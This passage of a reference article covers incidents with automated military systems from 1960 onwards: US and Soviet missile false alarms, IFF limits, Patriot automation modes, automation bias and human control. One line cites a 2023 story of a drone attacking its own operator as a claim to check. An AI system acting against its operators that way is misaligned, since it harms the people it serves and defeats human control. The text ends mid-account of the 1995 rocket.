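# Incidents and alleged incidents involving automated military systems, 1960 to 2026

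## How automated defences and warning systems reach a decision

Automated military systems help detect, identify or attack targets without a person directing each step. Early-warning systems use satellites, radars and computers meant to detect a missile attack and report it to commanders. Air-defence systems track aircraft and missiles and fire on them. Automated systems also include uncrewed aircraft, loitering munitions (small aircraft with a warhead that wait over an area and then dive on a target) and targeting decision-support systems (software that combines data to propose or rank targets for people to approve). These systems are widespread, and *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) cites an estimate that 89 states operate air-defence systems.

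Since 1960 these systems have been involved in a long series of accidents, near-accidents and disputed episodes. Early-warning systems in the United States and the Soviet Union raised false alarms of attack. Air-defence crews have shot down airliners and have killed their own or allied forces by mistake (fratricide). Since about 2020 much of the argument has been about whether a weapon in Libya chose its own targets and how far software shaped the choice of targets in Gaza. The evidence is very uneven. Investigators of some older incidents had recordings of what the consoles displayed, but for several recent ones the public has only a few lines in a United Nations report or the word of unnamed officers.

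A machine fault alone seldom fully explains any of these cases. The US Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines "failure" broadly enough to cover coding errors, human error, faulty interaction between people and machines, lost communications, jamming, decoys and unanticipated situations. A minor episode from 2013 shows why the definition needs to be so broad. At the start of a joint test off the US East Coast, the Navy's Aegis system, which links radar, computers and missiles on its warships, could not come online. The Pentagon's test office (DOT&E) traced the problem to an error in the published start-up procedure for one piece of equipment (*Mark XIIA Mode 5 IFF*).

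Operator error can be an incomplete explanation for an accident. Ding (2024), in the *Texas National Security Review*, accepts that human error contributed to the military software accidents he studied, but argues that the way the armed forces developed the systems "set end-users up to fail".

### From detection to firing

Nearly all the cases follow the same sequence. A sensor detects something. A computer forms a track, which is a running record of one detected object, with a number, a position, a speed and an identity assigned by software or an operator. Rules then determine whether to warn or engage, a person approves the action or fails to stop it, and a weapon fires. In an early-warning system, the sequence ends with a message to commanders, who may have weapons to launch.

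Each link can fail in its own ways. A sensor measures only energy. The infrared seeker of the basic Stinger, a shoulder-fired missile, responds to heat, and the US Army manual *FM 44-46* lists bodies of water, bare hillsides and white clouds among the things that reflect enough sunlight to act as false targets. At the tracking stage, a computer can create a track with no object behind it, or swap the track numbers of two aircraft that pass close together, so that each carries the other's identity. *Mark XIIA Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) Mode 5*, an early Pentagon summary of tests on new identification equipment, lists false targets and track swapping among the deficiencies.

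Early information also affects where people further down the chain look. When a Stinger team gets a general warning of an approaching aircraft, *FM 44-46* has one member narrow his search to 40 degrees while the other keeps watching the whole sector, because the bearing may be wrong. When the cue comes from a Sentinel radar, both may narrow their search to between 5 and 10 degrees on either side of it. This is sensible because the radar is a better sensor, but it leaves neither member watching the rest of the sector.

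The rules for engagement depend on combinations of facts. Under the same manual, an aircraft becomes a "potential threat" if it is heading for the protected area and fails to answer a radio challenge correctly. The gunner may then activate the missile but may not fire until the team leader judges the aircraft hostile, which he must do by sight if it has a crew. The manual allows him to judge an uncrewed aircraft by elimination if it is too slow to be a fighter or bomber, it does not look like a helicopter, and someone else has reported that no friendly drones are in the area.

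### What a radio challenge can establish

That challenge is IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio query that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers with a code. The American Mark XII system sends its query at 1.03 gigahertz and receives the answer at 1.09 gigahertz. A Stinger gunner hears the result as tones. Two beeps mean the aircraft gave the correct encrypted reply (Mode 4) and is a friend. Without that reply, the equipment automatically tries the less secure Mode 3, and a single long beep means a possible friend. A string of short beeps means a wrong answer or none, and silence means the equipment is broken or unplugged.

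According to the manual, the string of short beeps means "unknown". The system cannot identify an aircraft as an enemy. *Combat Identification Systems* (1995), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's auditors, points out that question-and-answer IFF identifies only friends that carry compatible, working equipment. An enemy bomber and a friendly one with a dead transponder produce the same beeps.

Engineers have since improved the identification of friendly aircraft. Mode 5, the successor to Mode 4, has stronger encryption and staggers replies at random so that those from aircraft flying close together do not interfere with each other. It also has a "lethal interrogation", a final query before a weapon is released, which a transponder can answer even on standby. In the 2013 test, however, DOT&E found that both Aegis and Patriot, the US Army's main air-defence missile system, needed to improve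 their ability to use this query. Some command aircraft and posts also could not pass Mode 5 identifications to other units over the forces' shared data link, because the services had not all adopted the same version of the message standard.

An invented example shows how uncertainty about an aircraft's identity can be lost before the decision to fire. An air-defence unit sees 200 friendly flights and 4 enemy flights in a week. Transponders fail on 2 per cent of the friendly flights, so 4 friendly and 4 enemy aircraft send no identification signal, and an aircraft without a signal is equally likely to be either. The software correctly labels one such aircraft "unknown", but an operator who has heard talk of a raid changes the label to "hostile". The data link copies the track to a second unit, where the screen shows a red symbol, a speed and a shrinking range, but not the even odds or the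 talk of a raid. The rules there permit fire at hostile aircraft within a certain distance. The officer in charge has twenty seconds, checks the colour and range, and approves firing. The aircraft is a friendly transport on its way home. The officer can truthfully say afterwards that the system showed a hostile aircraft, and an inspection of the second unit's equipment would find no fault.

### In the loop and on the loop

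That officer was "in the loop", meaning that a person had to approve the engagement. A person "on the loop" watches the system and can stop it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an Army engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot, describes how the system allows both. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it engages whatever meets its criteria unless an operator intervenes. The crew can abort a missile in flight in either mode. Identification has a separate automatic or manual setting, so a crew can approve every shot while the computer makes every identification.

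Automatic modes exist because some attacks leave no time for human decisions. Hawley judges engaging a ballistic missile too complex and too fast for direct human participation, and thinks a large salvo could overwhelm a crew that insisted on approving each shot. He objects to where the Army used the automation. Patriot's automatic logic came from Safeguard, a short-lived American defence designed to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there is little else it could hit. Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft and ambiguous tracks, and its automatic mode is nearly all-or-nothing, so operators have few chances to influence a decision before the missile launches.

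The US Department of Defense uses slightly different terms. It calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further human action, and "operator-supervised" if it does this while someone can intervene and stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. By these definitions, Patriot, which the Army first fielded in 1984, is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon when in automatic mode. American policy does not forbid such weapons. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) lists the supposed requirement for a human in the loop among the myths about the department's directive on these weapons, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" without defining what level is appropriate. By July 2026 the White House had told the department to review and update the directive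 within 90 days.

The same weapon can be classed as autonomous or semi-autonomous depending on how it is used, not only on what it can do. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril. The drone can carry out a whole mission by itself, and Anduril has marketed it as having an operator on the loop, but in 2023 the company's chief executive said that an operator still made the final decision on each target.

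How much the person contributes is harder to establish than which mode was on. In Hawley's experience, people are very poor at watching a system that nearly always works and then intervening well on the rare occasions when it fails. He calls an automated weapon with a badly trained crew "a de facto fully automated system". Bode and Watts, who examined 28 air-defence systems, argue that decades of using such systems have gradually reduced human control over particular decisions to fire. The two accounts are compatible, though Hawley, unlike many critics of these weapons, thinks that better training and more wariness could make a high degree of automation safe enough to use.

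Automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine reports and neglect evidence against it, recurs in the investigations. Long stretches of correct operation encourage it by making checks seem less necessary. Hawley counts this kind of over-reliance among the main causes of the Patriot shootdowns of friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003.

Scenario fulfilment is the tendency to interpret incoming data as fitting an event one already expects. The usual example is from 1988, when the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655. For assigning blame, it matters whether people misread a display that may have been right, as in scenario fulfilment, or believed one that was wrong, as in automation bias.

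### Written rules and learned classifiers

In most of the cases before 2015, the automation followed rules that engineers had written. For example, a rule might classify an object as a missile if it exceeded a certain speed on a certain heading and angle of descent. Hawley calls such rules "brittle" because they work well in the situations their designers had in mind but badly in ambiguous ones. But investigators can read the rules, so if a threshold was too loose, they can find it in the code or a table of values, and someone can change it.

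To build a machine-learned classifier, developers show a program many labelled examples, such as images of tanks and lorries, and an automatic procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until it sorts the examples well. In use, the program gives each new image a score for each category. Its mistakes depend on what the examples contained, and they can be hard to predict or to explain afterwards. According to *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, a policy brief on AI in targeting, militaries already have loitering munitions that recognise targets by computer vision, though people usually approve the attacks. Ukrainian intelligence has described the V2U, a Russian loitering munition deployed in February 2025, as autonomous. Just Security writes that it can reportedly find, select and attack a target without an operator.

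Learned classification and autonomy are separate. Israel's Harpy drone could detect and attack radar transmitters by itself from the early 1990s, and homing on a radar signal does not require machine learning. A learned classifier may only suggest an identity to an analyst, leaving the other steps in the decision unchanged.

### Four questions for each case

Most reported events did happen, but the 2023 story of an American drone that attacked its own operator is a reason to check whether each one did.

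It is hard to tell from wreckage whether a weapon attacked autonomously, because it may have had an autonomous mode that its users never switched on. This is the main question in the dispute over Libya, where some analysts think a Turkish-made drone attacked autonomously and the manufacturer denies it.

One way to judge whether automation caused an incident is to imagine it twice, first with the same crew and information but no software, and then with the software but no crew. If the crew would have fired anyway, automation was not the cause. If the system would not have fired, the crew overrode something that was working. Many real cases have no clear answer in either version because the crew's information came from the software.

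Finally, the reliability of an account depends on who gives it and on what evidence. Manufacturers have products to protect, and armed services often investigate themselves. In August 1988, before the Navy's report on Flight 655 was public, Pentagon sources told reporters that the sailors of the *Vincennes*, not its Aegis system, were at fault. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* noted that Navy leaders had feared for weeks for the future of the controversial system. Their interest in that finding is a reason to seek the underlying data, though it does not make the finding false. Such data are often secret. After the 2013 identification test, the Pentagon put the details of the deficiencies in Patriot and Aegis into a classified assessment, so outsiders know of them only in outline.

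## False missile warnings in the United States, 1960 to 1980

American radars and computers falsely reported Soviet missile attacks several times between 1960 and 1980. The United States never launched a missile in response, but bomber crews started their engines and fighters took off. Memoranda from the time describe the later alarms almost minute by minute. Some became public only recently, including the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alerts* (1980), which the government released in part in January 2025.

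### Moonrise at Thule, 1960

In October 1960 a radar at Thule, Greenland, picked up echoes from the Moon, which led to a report of a missile attack. The radar was part of the new Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), which could give about 15 minutes' notice of an attack.

A radar finds an object's distance by timing the echo of a pulse. This works only if the echo returns before the next pulse leaves. A later echo looks like a quick return from a more recent pulse, so the radar calculates a distance that is far too short. Suppose a radar sends 25 pulses a second (a round number, not Thule's actual setting). Each echo then has 40 milliseconds to return, which is enough for objects up to 6,000 kilometres away. An echo from the Moon, 386,000 kilometres away, takes about 2.57 seconds. By then the radar has sent 64 more pulses, and the echo arrives 13 milliseconds after the last one,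 as an echo from an object 2,000 kilometres away would.

A radar that can find a warhead thousands of kilometres away can also detect the Moon, despite the Moon's much greater distance. Echoes weaken with the fourth power of distance, but the Moon's disc covers more than 9 million square kilometres, compared with perhaps one square metre for a warhead.

People quickly understood that the report caused by the moonrise was false, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), which draws on a formerly top-secret history of American warning systems. This is better evidence than the popular retellings, in which the moonrise nearly started a war. Retellings often add that officers were reassured because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. Khrushchev did attend the United Nations that autumn, but it is harder to establish how much this influenced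 anyone on duty. The main error was in the design, since the radar had detected a real object and its processing had not allowed for one so far away.

### Checking one sensor against another

By the 1970s the United States had two ways to detect missiles: satellites detected the infrared glow of rocket motors, and ground radars tracked the missiles themselves. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater describe this "dual phenomenology" as a fundamental feature of the system. The two kinds of sensor rely on different physical effects, so a hot spot that resembles a rocket motor in satellite data does not produce a missile track on radar.

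There might be little time for the check. A Soviet land-based missile would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and the BMEWS radars would detect it several minutes after the satellites did. A missile launched from a submarine could arrive sooner and destroy command posts. Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, therefore prepared its aircraft to escape before anyone had confirmed an attack.

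All the sensors sent their data to NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air-defence command, inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. NORAD analysed the data and sent the results to SAC in Nebraska, to the Pentagon's command centre and to an alternate centre in Maryland. Those three posts also received data directly from the satellites and from the Pave Paws radars, which scanned for missiles launched from submarines, so officers there could compare NORAD's conclusions with some of the original data.

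When something looked unusual, the posts held a conference by telephone. Hart and Goldwater counted 1,544 routine "missile display conferences" in 1979 and 2,159 in the first half of 1980. Officers called another 78 conferences in 1979 and 69 in the first half of 1980 to evaluate possible threats to North America. Four times in those 18 months, they held a "threat assessment conference", in which they brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and began measures to protect the forces. Nobody had ever convened the highest level, a "missile attack conference", which would have included the president.

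One of the four false warnings came on 3 October 1979. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, described joining the call about it at four in the morning. A West Coast radar had reported, with high confidence, that a missile from a submarine would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. No second radar confirmed the report, and the officers did not raise the alarm further. The radar had actually detected a rocket body about to fall out of orbit. Odom told Brzezinski that the experience was "chilling", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

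The order in which sensors reported was another check on a warning. *Daily Report Item* (Odom, 1978) describes a seven-minute conference in June 1978 over a computer error at a radar called PARCS. PARCS would have been among the last sensors to detect an incoming missile, so a real attack was unlikely to appear there first.

### A simulated attack on live screens, 1979

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass missile attack. The National Security Archive puts the number of missiles shown at 1,400. The data came from a simulation that NORAD was using to test its new computer system, 427M, and somehow entered the live warning display. The system then automatically sent the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain, as its designers had intended for real warnings.

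Defense Secretary Harold Brown described what followed in a report to Carter, attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). NORAD's staff could not tell at once that the attack was simulated, and the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference. But within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that data received directly from the satellites and radars did not match NORAD's display. Both systems were working. The satellites showed no launches, and the radars showed no submarine missiles, although NORAD's display had more than 200. Brown wrote that the conference conclusively judged the attack false less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, counted from when the test data appeared to when NORAD made its formal assessment. The different start and end points may explain the discrepancy.

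Ten fighters took off in the meantime, as did the National Emergency Airborne Command Post, the aircraft from which a president could direct a nuclear war, though the president was not on board. Accounts disagree about whether nuclear forces went on alert. Daryl Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, says that American bombers and missiles went on full alert. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that nobody had ordered higher alert measures for any nuclear force. Brown had reason to reassure the president, but his statement was specific and appeared in a top-secret report, so it is probably more reliable.

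Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong training tape, but investigators were less certain. Lieutenant General James Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, wrote to the Air Force chief of staff that four months of work had not reproduced the exact failure of the Message Generator Recorder. The cause might have been human error, computer error or both. The unsuccessful tests did not settle which, because an intermittent fault and an operator's unrecorded action would each be hard to recreate.

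The way NORAD was organised had made the accident possible. Its officers had asked for a separate computer for tests but, according to the National Security Archive, did not get one because of a lack of funds. After the alarm, Brown told Carter that new rules had eliminated any chance of a repeat. Under these rules, nobody could connect the test computer to the main system without coordinating it and warning everyone concerned.

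The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) records that test data was nevertheless mistaken for real data twice the following March. On 5 March the computer of a new Pave Paws radar, not yet in service, identified a simulated target as real. On 6 March an operator at a satellite ground station in Australia set a switch to the wrong position, and the station sent out test data as real. The Joint Staff blamed the operator, but the Pentagon's research chief, in a memorandum, blamed a mistaken order from Colorado. This time a general was supervising each test. For the second test, staff had also warned all participants 72 hours in advance and opened a telephone line between them. Those involved recognised both errors at once, and no forces reacted.

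### False numbers from a failed chip, 1980

The next alarms came from the equipment that carried NORAD's conclusions to the other posts. NORAD continuously sent filler messages through this equipment so that each post could see that its line was working. The messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In May and June 1980, a failing chip in the minicomputer that prepared the messages replaced some of the zeros with 2s.

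It did this at random, in different parts of messages to different posts, so their screens disagreed. NORAD's own screen received its data by another route and stayed clear. NORAD had no display of what it was sending to the other posts. The numbers below come from Brown's memorandum to Carter (Department of Defense, *False Missile Alert*, 1980) and a NORAD talking paper (Budura, *3/6 June False Indications*, 1980).

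| Date | SAC | Pentagon | Alternate centre | NORAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 2,020 | none | 9,000 | none |
| 3 June | 2, then 200, later 2,020 | 200, then 220 | none | none |
| 6 June | 2,000 | 6 | 2,020 | none |

Engineers identified the chip as a 74175, a common part that stores four bits. In the usual binary codes for digits, one wrong bit turns 0 (0000) into 2 (0010). That fits most of the numbers, but turning 0 into 6 (0110) or 9 (1001) would take two wrong bits, and the official account of random 2s does not explain those digits.

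The error of 28 May lasted six seconds, and nobody took any alert action. On 3 June, at about 2:26 a.m. in Washington, SAC's screen showed two submarine-launched missiles and, 18 seconds later, more. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had detected nothing. SAC's duty officer still sent the bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start the engines, because standing instructions required this on any indication of attack. The screen soon cleared, and the crews shut down their engines but stayed on board. Then new numbers appeared at SAC and, twelve minutes into the incident, at the Pentagon. The Pentagon display later showed 220 land-based missiles as having already landed, which the officers could see was untrue.

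The Pentagon's duty officer called a missile display conference and then raised it to a threat assessment conference. According to Hart and Goldwater, the second step was meant to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But a threat assessment conference also set off protective measures, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had already confirmed that there was no attack, then stayed in the air for several hours. The president's airborne command post taxied into position at Andrews Air Force Base near Washington but did not take off. SAC ended its alert 33 minutes after the first false number.

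No SAC bomber or tanker taxied or took off. It is less clear what the missile crews did. The National Security Archive cites a New York Times report that they went to a higher state of alert and that submarine crews also received word, but the Pentagon fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) circulated two days after the alarm covers only aircraft.

NORAD then installed what Budura calls a "software trap", meant to recognise the error and block the false data. It also returned its computers to their 3 June configuration to try to reproduce the fault. On the afternoon of 6 June the fault returned, the trap failed to catch it immediately, and SAC's crews started their engines again. Brown did not tell Carter why the trap had failed. One likely reason is that it did not check the message's whole path. The chip was in the last device before the transmission line, so an earlier check would have found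 only correct zeros. NORAD's later programs followed each message through its entire preparation and compared the output with the input.

The second alarm, on 6 June, was shorter. Within minutes, NORAD reported that there was no threat, and the display conference lasted only two minutes. SAC stayed on alert for 17 minutes, probably because false numbers continued to appear for most of that time. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) lists another threat assessment conference on that date. This appears to be a mistake, because the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written on the day of the alarm, puts the response below that level.

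### The call to Brzezinski

The best-known story about these alarms comes from Robert Gates, a member of Carter's National Security Council staff who later directed the CIA. Gates wrote in his memoir that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from telephoning Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no missiles and that someone had put exercise tapes into the computer.

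The National Security Archive placed this call on 9 November 1979. Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980, but Global Issues' *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) uses almost the same words and places it in the November alarm. The mention of exercise tapes suggests November. The hour fits June, as does the figure of 2,200, which consists of 2s and zeros like most of the numbers from the faulty chip. Odom also wrote that he had monitored the conference call on the night of 3 June and found it "eerie". Brzezinski's note to Carter after that alarm, *Missile Warning Incident*, deals with the computers and does not mention a call, but he could have told the president in person. June seems more likely, though Gates may have combined details from two nights.

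### Safeguards and complacency

After June, NORAD removed missile counts from the filler messages, which then reported only the state of the line. It added a display of its outgoing messages and an alarm that sounded when a real warning went out. A permanent telephone link connected the command posts. Under most conditions, SAC's duty officer now had to compare NORAD's warning with data directly from the sensors before sending crews to their aircraft. NORAD also got the separate test centre it had wanted. *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (Bowsher, 1985) put the cost of fixing the 46-cent chip and the testing problems at more than $16 million.

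Hart and Goldwater concluded that the system as a whole had worked. The electronics produced false information, but people evaluated it correctly, and senior leaders would have had to make many more decisions between starting an engine and attacking the Soviet Union. Brown (1980) wrote in *False Missile Alerts* that the right people recognised the false signals within two or three minutes and that there was "no chance" of an irretrievable action.

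After the November alarm, Marshall Shulman, the State Department's senior adviser on Soviet affairs, wrote that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence". He was disturbed by how complacently officials handled them. The political scientist Scott Sagan later argued that officials blamed cheap chips and individual mistakes to avoid admitting organisational failures. Odom wrote in *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies* that the Joint Chiefs and SAC "cannot be left to review the problems alone", so he wanted an outside commission, which he hoped would also help Carter politically.

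In private, Brown did not seem complacent. He told Carter that the June failures had further weakened his confidence in the computers, and he considered the situation "very serious". He also worried that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a real one. The way NORAD ran the system is better evidence of complacency. NORAD spokesmen thought that computers or communications equipment sent out false information two or three times a year, yet nobody kept records of these events before June 1980. GAO traced the wider problems of 427M to divided management and to an order to use standard military computers that did not suit the work. Hart and Goldwater put more of the blame on slow procurement rules, but GAO found no evidence that those rules had caused the failures.

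The safeguards worked on these particular nights, but this is a weaker basis for predicting that they would work again. In November and June, the false data entered after the sensors, so the officers could check two kinds of sensor, and both were clear. In the Soviet false alarm of 1983, by contrast, the satellite system itself reported the launches. Sagan points out that a false alert during a Soviet missile test or a political crisis might have gone worse. On 15 March 1980, between the two sets of alarms, a Soviet training exercise launched four submarine missiles, and one seemed at first to be on a path that could reach the United States. If the chip had failed that day, the officers would have had a real launch on the sensors and false numbers on the screen.

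## The Soviet satellite alarm of 1983 and the Norwegian rocket of 1995

On 26 September 1983 the Soviet Union's warning satellites indicated that five American missiles were on their way. Similar satellites had helped American officers dismiss their own false alarms. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the satellites' control centre south of Moscow, correctly reported a false alarm, and popular accounts credit him with preventing a nuclear war. In January 1995 a Russian radar raised the alarm. This time it had detected a real rocket, a Norwegian one carrying scientific instruments.

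### The view from the Oko satellites

The satellite system, called Oko ("eye"), entered service in December 1982. *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002) describes the satellites' long, narrow orbits, which ranged from about 600 to 39,700 kilometres above the Earth. A satellite slows as it climbs, so each one spent most of its 12-hour orbit near its highest point. Once a day, that point was over northern Europe. From there, the American missile fields appeared close to the edge of the Earth's disc, so a rising missile would stand out against black space. American satellites looked down and had to distinguish missile exhaust from sunlit cloud and ground.

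Each Oko satellite had a good enough view for only about six hours a day, so continuous coverage required at least four. Seven were working in September 1983.

Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, believe that a filter on the satellites' infrared sensors admitted only a narrow band of wavelengths, near either 2.7 or 4.3 micrometres, at which the hot water vapour or carbon dioxide in missile exhaust glows strongly. The same gases in the cold atmosphere absorb those wavelengths. Sunlight reflected from the ground towards a satellite near the horizon crosses so much air that most of it is absorbed. The air also hid a missile until it had climbed at least 10 kilometres, which delayed detection.

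### How sunlight could look like a launch

High clouds weaken this protection because they lie above much of the absorbing air. Forden and colleagues calculated that when the alarm sounded, the satellite on watch, Cosmos 1382, was near the top of its orbit and in line with the Sun and Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana. Clouds usually scatter sunlight in all directions, but the researchers argue that this alignment, near the autumn equinox, could have made cloud tops reflect a concentrated beam toward the satellite. As different clouds caught the light, the computer would have counted one launch after another.

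A high-level Soviet commission reportedly found that the software had misprocessed the signal in difficult lighting, which supports part of this explanation (Podvig, 2025, *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*). Outside analysts inferred the clouds over Malmstrom and the mirror-like reflection, and they call this a guess. A mirror-like reflection is also hard to reconcile with the time of day. Shortly after midnight in Moscow was early afternoon in Montana, where the Sun stood about 40 degrees above the horizon. A level mirror would have reflected its light upwards at the same angle, but Oko's method required the satellite to be less than about 12 degrees above the horizon. Either the reflecting surfaces were tilted or the reflection was less mirror-like than the description suggests.

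The analysts found further support in an Oko satellite that the Soviet Union placed in geostationary orbit in 1984. It stayed above one point on the equator, at 24 degrees west over the Atlantic, and gave a second angle on the missile fields, so a single reflection was unlikely to obscure both views. The false alarm may have hastened this backup, but the Soviet Union already planned to use the position, which it had registered in 1981 for a newer kind of satellite.

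### What Petrov saw and reported

A siren sounded, and a red screen showed the word "launch". The computer indicated one missile at first and five within minutes. Petrov's crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault, but the operators watching the satellites' visual images could not see a launch. Petrov told the command post above him that the alarm was false. Sweeney (2022) writes in *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* that Petrov could relax only about 23 minutes later, when the missiles would already have hit.

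His best-known reason was the number of missiles. His training had led him to expect a massive American attack, and he later said that people "don't start it with only five missiles". He also knew that the new system was unreliable. According to a case study by the London think tank Chatham House, the console gave the warning its highest reliability rating, which made him suspicious because he did not think such a rating could be justified under those conditions. He still put the odds that the attack was real at "50/50".

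The ground radars showed nothing unusual, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* (2016). Many retellings also list this evidence, but it came later. Petrov told the Russian news agency TASS that he had called his superiors after two minutes. The radars could give perhaps 15 minutes' notice, about half the missiles' flight time, so they would have shown nothing by then even in a real attack.

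Interviews Petrov gave years later are the only source for his state of mind and for most of his reasons. PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), a hostile Russian article, points out that these interviews are inconsistent. He said in some that the lack of visual confirmation helped him decide, but in others that he had been forbidden to use what the visual operators told him. He also gave several reasons for leaving the army. The inconsistencies make it harder to reconstruct his reasoning exactly, but they do not cast doubt on the main facts. Yuri Votintsev, the former commander of the Soviet missile-defence forces, made the alarm public in 1993, and Podvig sees no reason to doubt that Petrov correctly called it false.

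Petrov believed that the investigators wanted a scapegoat for a system the authorities had rushed into service. He received a reprimand for errors in his logbook. A semi-official Russian history also describes a "stern conversation" between the defence minister and the system's chief designer.

### Why most alarms are false

Bayes' rule, which shows how far evidence should change the odds of something, provides a test of Petrov's reasoning. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack comes on one night in 100,000, that the satellites detect 99 per cent of attacks, and that they raise a false alarm on one quiet night in 1,000. In 100,000 nights there will be one attack and about 100 false alarms, so when the siren sounds, the chance of a real attack is about 1 in 100. Most alarms are false even though the satellites are right on 99.9 per cent of quiet nights, because quiet nights are so much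 more common than attacks.

The number of missiles, five, also affects the odds. Suppose 2 per cent of real attacks would begin with so few, but half of all false alarms would show so few. Five missiles are then 25 times as likely in a false alarm as in an attack, and the odds of an attack fall by a factor of 25. Suppose also that the radars would miss a real attack 5 per cent of the time, even once the missiles had come within range, and would correctly show nothing in 99 per cent of false satellite alarms. The lack of a radar detection then lowers the odds by a further factor of about 20.

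The right-hand column of the table repeats the calculation for an officer who thinks an attack is much more likely, with a probability of 1 in 1,000 on any given night.

| Evidence so far | Chance of attack if 1 night in 100,000 | Chance of attack if 1 night in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite alarm | 1 in 102 | 1 in 2 |
| Only five missiles | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 26 |
| Radars silent when missiles should be visible | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 500 |

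The fearful officer starts from Petrov's "50/50", but the small number of missiles alone is enough to make a false alarm much more likely. The four later reported launches should not have raised the odds of an attack much, because whatever could cause one false reading could cause more. Chatham House writes that readings from other Oko satellites matched those from the first. If so, they would have been stronger evidence of an attack, though sunlight might have affected those satellites too. The position of Cosmos 1382 alone would then be a weaker explanation for the alarm.

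The 2 per cent is the weakest number in the example because it depends on a theory of how the United States would start a war. If the United States might begin with a few missiles aimed at Soviet leaders or radars, seeing only five missiles would be much less reassuring. The starting odds can also change during an alarm. Podvig (2006) warns in *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch* that a severe enough false alarm could itself overturn the belief that relations are too good for an attack.

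### What stood between the alarm and a launch

Petrov did not control any missiles. His centre was below the command posts of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff. In *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, Forden writes that Petrov refused to pass the alert to his superiors, but Podvig thinks the first alarm probably went all the way to the General Staff automatically. On this account, Petrov's report contradicting the alarm followed it up the chain.

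If the General Staff had believed the alarm, its duty officer would have set up a conference call with the political and military leaders. They could have issued a "preliminary command", which prepared the forces to receive a launch order. In peacetime the weapons physically could not carry one out. Soviet procedure was then to wait for confirmation of the attack, normally by detecting nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *Did Stanislav Petrov save the world in 1983* (2022), also by Podvig, argues that the popular story wrongly assumes a policy of launching on warning, before any warhead had landed. The Soviet Union had planned to absorb an attack and retaliate with what survived. By 1983 it was preparing to launch during an attack, but still only after the first explosions.

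Earlier Soviet alarms support this view. In January 1978 a commander at a radar site in the Far East ran the live computer in training mode to impress a visiting party official. Warning of a simulated Chinese attack reached every higher command post, including the General Staff, and the early-warning army cancelled the warning about seven minutes before the supposed impact. Nobody began the launch procedure. In the mid-1970s a technical fault sent an order to go on combat alert to about thirty missile command centres, and only one obeyed.

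Those events took place in calmer years than 1983. Three weeks before Petrov's alarm, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board, and Soviet leaders feared an American first strike. Chatham House thinks the alarm could very easily have led to nuclear retaliation, but accepts in the same study that the Soviet Union probably did not plan to launch on warning alone. Forden suggests the outcome might have been different if sunlight had produced hundreds of false launch detections. Podvig's account of the procedure rests mainly on memoirs and interviews, and he acknowledges that the Soviet Union had the technical means to launch on warning. In 2000 he was one of the three analysts who called the incident "all but disastrous".

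Vasily Lata, a retired Russian general, told the PIR Center that the satellites were still being tested and were not yet part of the system for controlling the nuclear forces, which would make the danger smaller still. His account is hard to reconcile with Podvig's evidence that the military had accepted the satellites for service nine months before the alarm and that the alarm reached the General Staff.

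The evidence does not support the claim that Petrov alone prevented a nuclear war. Other people would probably have recognised the error, and a launch would have required several more decisions. But he could not know how his superiors would react, and if he had reported that the attack was real, the first human check on the computer would have been lost. Podvig thinks the danger is exaggerated but still says that nobody knows what would have happened after such a report.

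### The Norwegian rocket, 1995

On the morning of 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a Black Brant XII rocket from the Norwegian island of Andøya to study the northern lights. It climbed to about 1,500 kilometres and was detected by a Russian early-warning radar at Olenegorsk, on the Kola peninsula.

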